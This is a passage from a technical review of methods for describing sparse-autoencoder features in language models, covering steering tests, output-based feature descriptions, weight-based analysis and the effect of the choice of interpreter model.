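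The result can also depend on the strength of the intervention. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B whose top examples suggest that it represents AI disclaimers, such as a chatbot's reminder that it is only an AI. The model normally gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strongly amplifying the feature reduced that share to zero, the opposite of what the description suggests. At an intermediate strength, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. In Gemma 2 2B, they found a cleaner change of voice, where suppressing a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we". It's unclear how common such changes are. A check of 50 Qwen features found no other coherent changes,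 but the text had already broken down at the strengths that changed its style.

Testing features one at a time can miss effects as well. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of three Qwen features, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tire. When they suppressed all three, the model kept the sentence structure but filled it with placeholder words in 7 of 72 completions. Random changes of the same overall size did this in 6 of 2,400. Each feature could apparently make up for the loss of another, so testing any one alone would have made it look unnecessary.

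The FADE paper reports two further weaknesses in its method. It doesn't detect when a neuron suppresses a concept, which makes scores too low. It also doesn't check that the steered text makes sense, so a model that just repeated "hair" could get the maximum score.

A low faithfulness score alone therefore doesn't show that the description is wrong. Researchers can learn more by changing one thing at a time, such as by testing a second description of the same feature at the same strengths. If no description scores well, the feature or the test is the more likely cause.

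### Describing a feature from its outputs

If interpreters are poor at describing effects because they read only inputs, an obvious remedy is to show them the effects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* tries two ways of doing this:

- **Vocabulary projection** multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix and gives the interpreter the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest.
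- **Token change** amplifies the feature on 32 short, random texts and gives the interpreter the tokens whose logits changed the most on average.

The first method only calculates what the feature would contribute if later layers didn't alter that contribution, which probably explains why that method did worse in early layers. The second measures the effects of an actual intervention.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these descriptions with ones based on activating text, using GPT-4o mini as the interpreter. In their output test, the model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think" while the feature is steered at four strengths, set by KL divergence. They do the same with two random features. A judge, also GPT-4o mini, reads the description and the three sets of texts, then picks the set that it thinks belongs to the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The input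 test is a generation test, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro writes five sentences that fit the description and five that don't. The description passes if the first five have the higher average activation.

Descriptions based on the text that activates a feature generally did better on the input test, and those based on the tokens it promotes did better on the output test. For Gemma 2, combining both kinds of evidence improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. Giving the interpreter all the raw evidence usually worked better on the input test, while joining the finished descriptions worked better on the output test.

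Combining the input and output descriptions can also reveal something that neither shows alone. One feature is active on text about business and competition, but it promotes words about war. Together, these suggest that it represents war as a business metaphor, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". When the researchers compared input and output descriptions for 100 features that had passed both tests, 41% of the pairs were similar. In 23%, the two together gave a fuller description, and in another 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one. The other 13% had no clear connection.

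The output test has the same weakness as scoring with random text. The two other sets come from random features, so the judge could match the texts about war to a description as vague as "conflict", "history" or "politics". A stricter test would include a set produced by steering a closely related feature. The better methods got about 66% right for features in the residual stream (the running list of activations that each layer adds to), but only 45% to 50% for features in MLP layers.

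Output-based descriptions can also help with features that have no known activating text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts based on the tokens that 1,850 supposedly dead features promote, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% in MLP layers. In most successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the usual beginning-of-text marker. Such a prompt shows that the feature can activate, but one token out of context is weak evidence about what the feature does in normal text.

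### Reading a feature from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, analyze features without example text or an interpreter. Multiplying a feature's direction in the SAE's encoder by the model's token embeddings shows which input tokens should switch the feature on. Multiplying its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, as in vocabulary projection, shows which output tokens the feature promotes. For one feature in Gemma 2 9B, the promoted tokens include "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled", so its effect is clear without a written description.

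Most features have no coherent list of output tokens. To count a list as coherent, Liu and Deng required the top ten tokens to have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the feature's effect to be concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of the features per layer passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These shares depend on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set so that half the features in one chosen layer would pass each requirement, so the pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features had a coherent list of output tokens, but more than half did in the last layer. Coherent lists of input tokens became less common in later layers.

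They then checked these predictions by setting features to zero on the prompts that activated them most. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a feature with a coherent list changed the logit of its top token more than removing a comparable feature without one. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for features with a coherent list and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. A drop of 0.8 in a token's logit cuts its odds by more than half. Unlike steering, this test removes a contribution the feature was already making, although the effect is probably larger than usual on the prompts that activate the feature most.

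Some of the remaining features affect attention, the mechanism by which a model carries information from one token to another. A feature can change which earlier tokens the model draws on, or make later tokens more likely to attend to the token where the feature is active. Removing features identified from the model's weights as having these roles typically changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as removing comparable features. A list of the words a feature promotes, or a summary of the text that activates it, would not normally reveal these roles.

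These methods depend on the vocabulary and the weights, which limits them. For example, a feature that tracks position in a text has no natural list of tokens. But the methods provide evidence that is independent of any interpreter.

### What the choice of interpreter changes

A stronger interpreter doesn't seem to be much better at describing a feature's effect on the output if it reads only activating text. In FADE's comparison, faithfulness was between 0.17 and 0.19 for the four strongest interpreters, including GPT-4o, and only the smallest Llama fell as low as 0.10. Replacing the activating text with promoted tokens made a bigger difference than switching among those four. Activating text often doesn't show the feature's effect, so even a very good interpreter can only guess at it.

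Access to the subject model matters more than access to the interpreter. Outsiders need an open-weight subject model to steer a feature or set it to zero, just as they do to record activations, but the interpreter can be closed. A judge that picks one of three sets of texts can also be closed. The intervention score used by Paulo and colleagues is different because, like surprisal scoring, it needs the probability of text that the researchers supply.

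Some tests described as causal don't measure a feature's effect on the model's output. For example, He and colleagues assess the "causal validity" of SAEExplainer's descriptions by checking whether text written from a description activates the feature, which tests only what causes the feature to activate.

An interpreter that takes feature directions as input, such as the one by Meng and colleagues, might better describe a feature's effect on the output, because the decoder direction determines what the feature adds to the model's activations. But that interpreter was trained on Neuronpedia's descriptions, most of which are based on activating text, so it has probably learned to describe the inputs that activate a feature. Training it on output-based descriptions as well might correct this.
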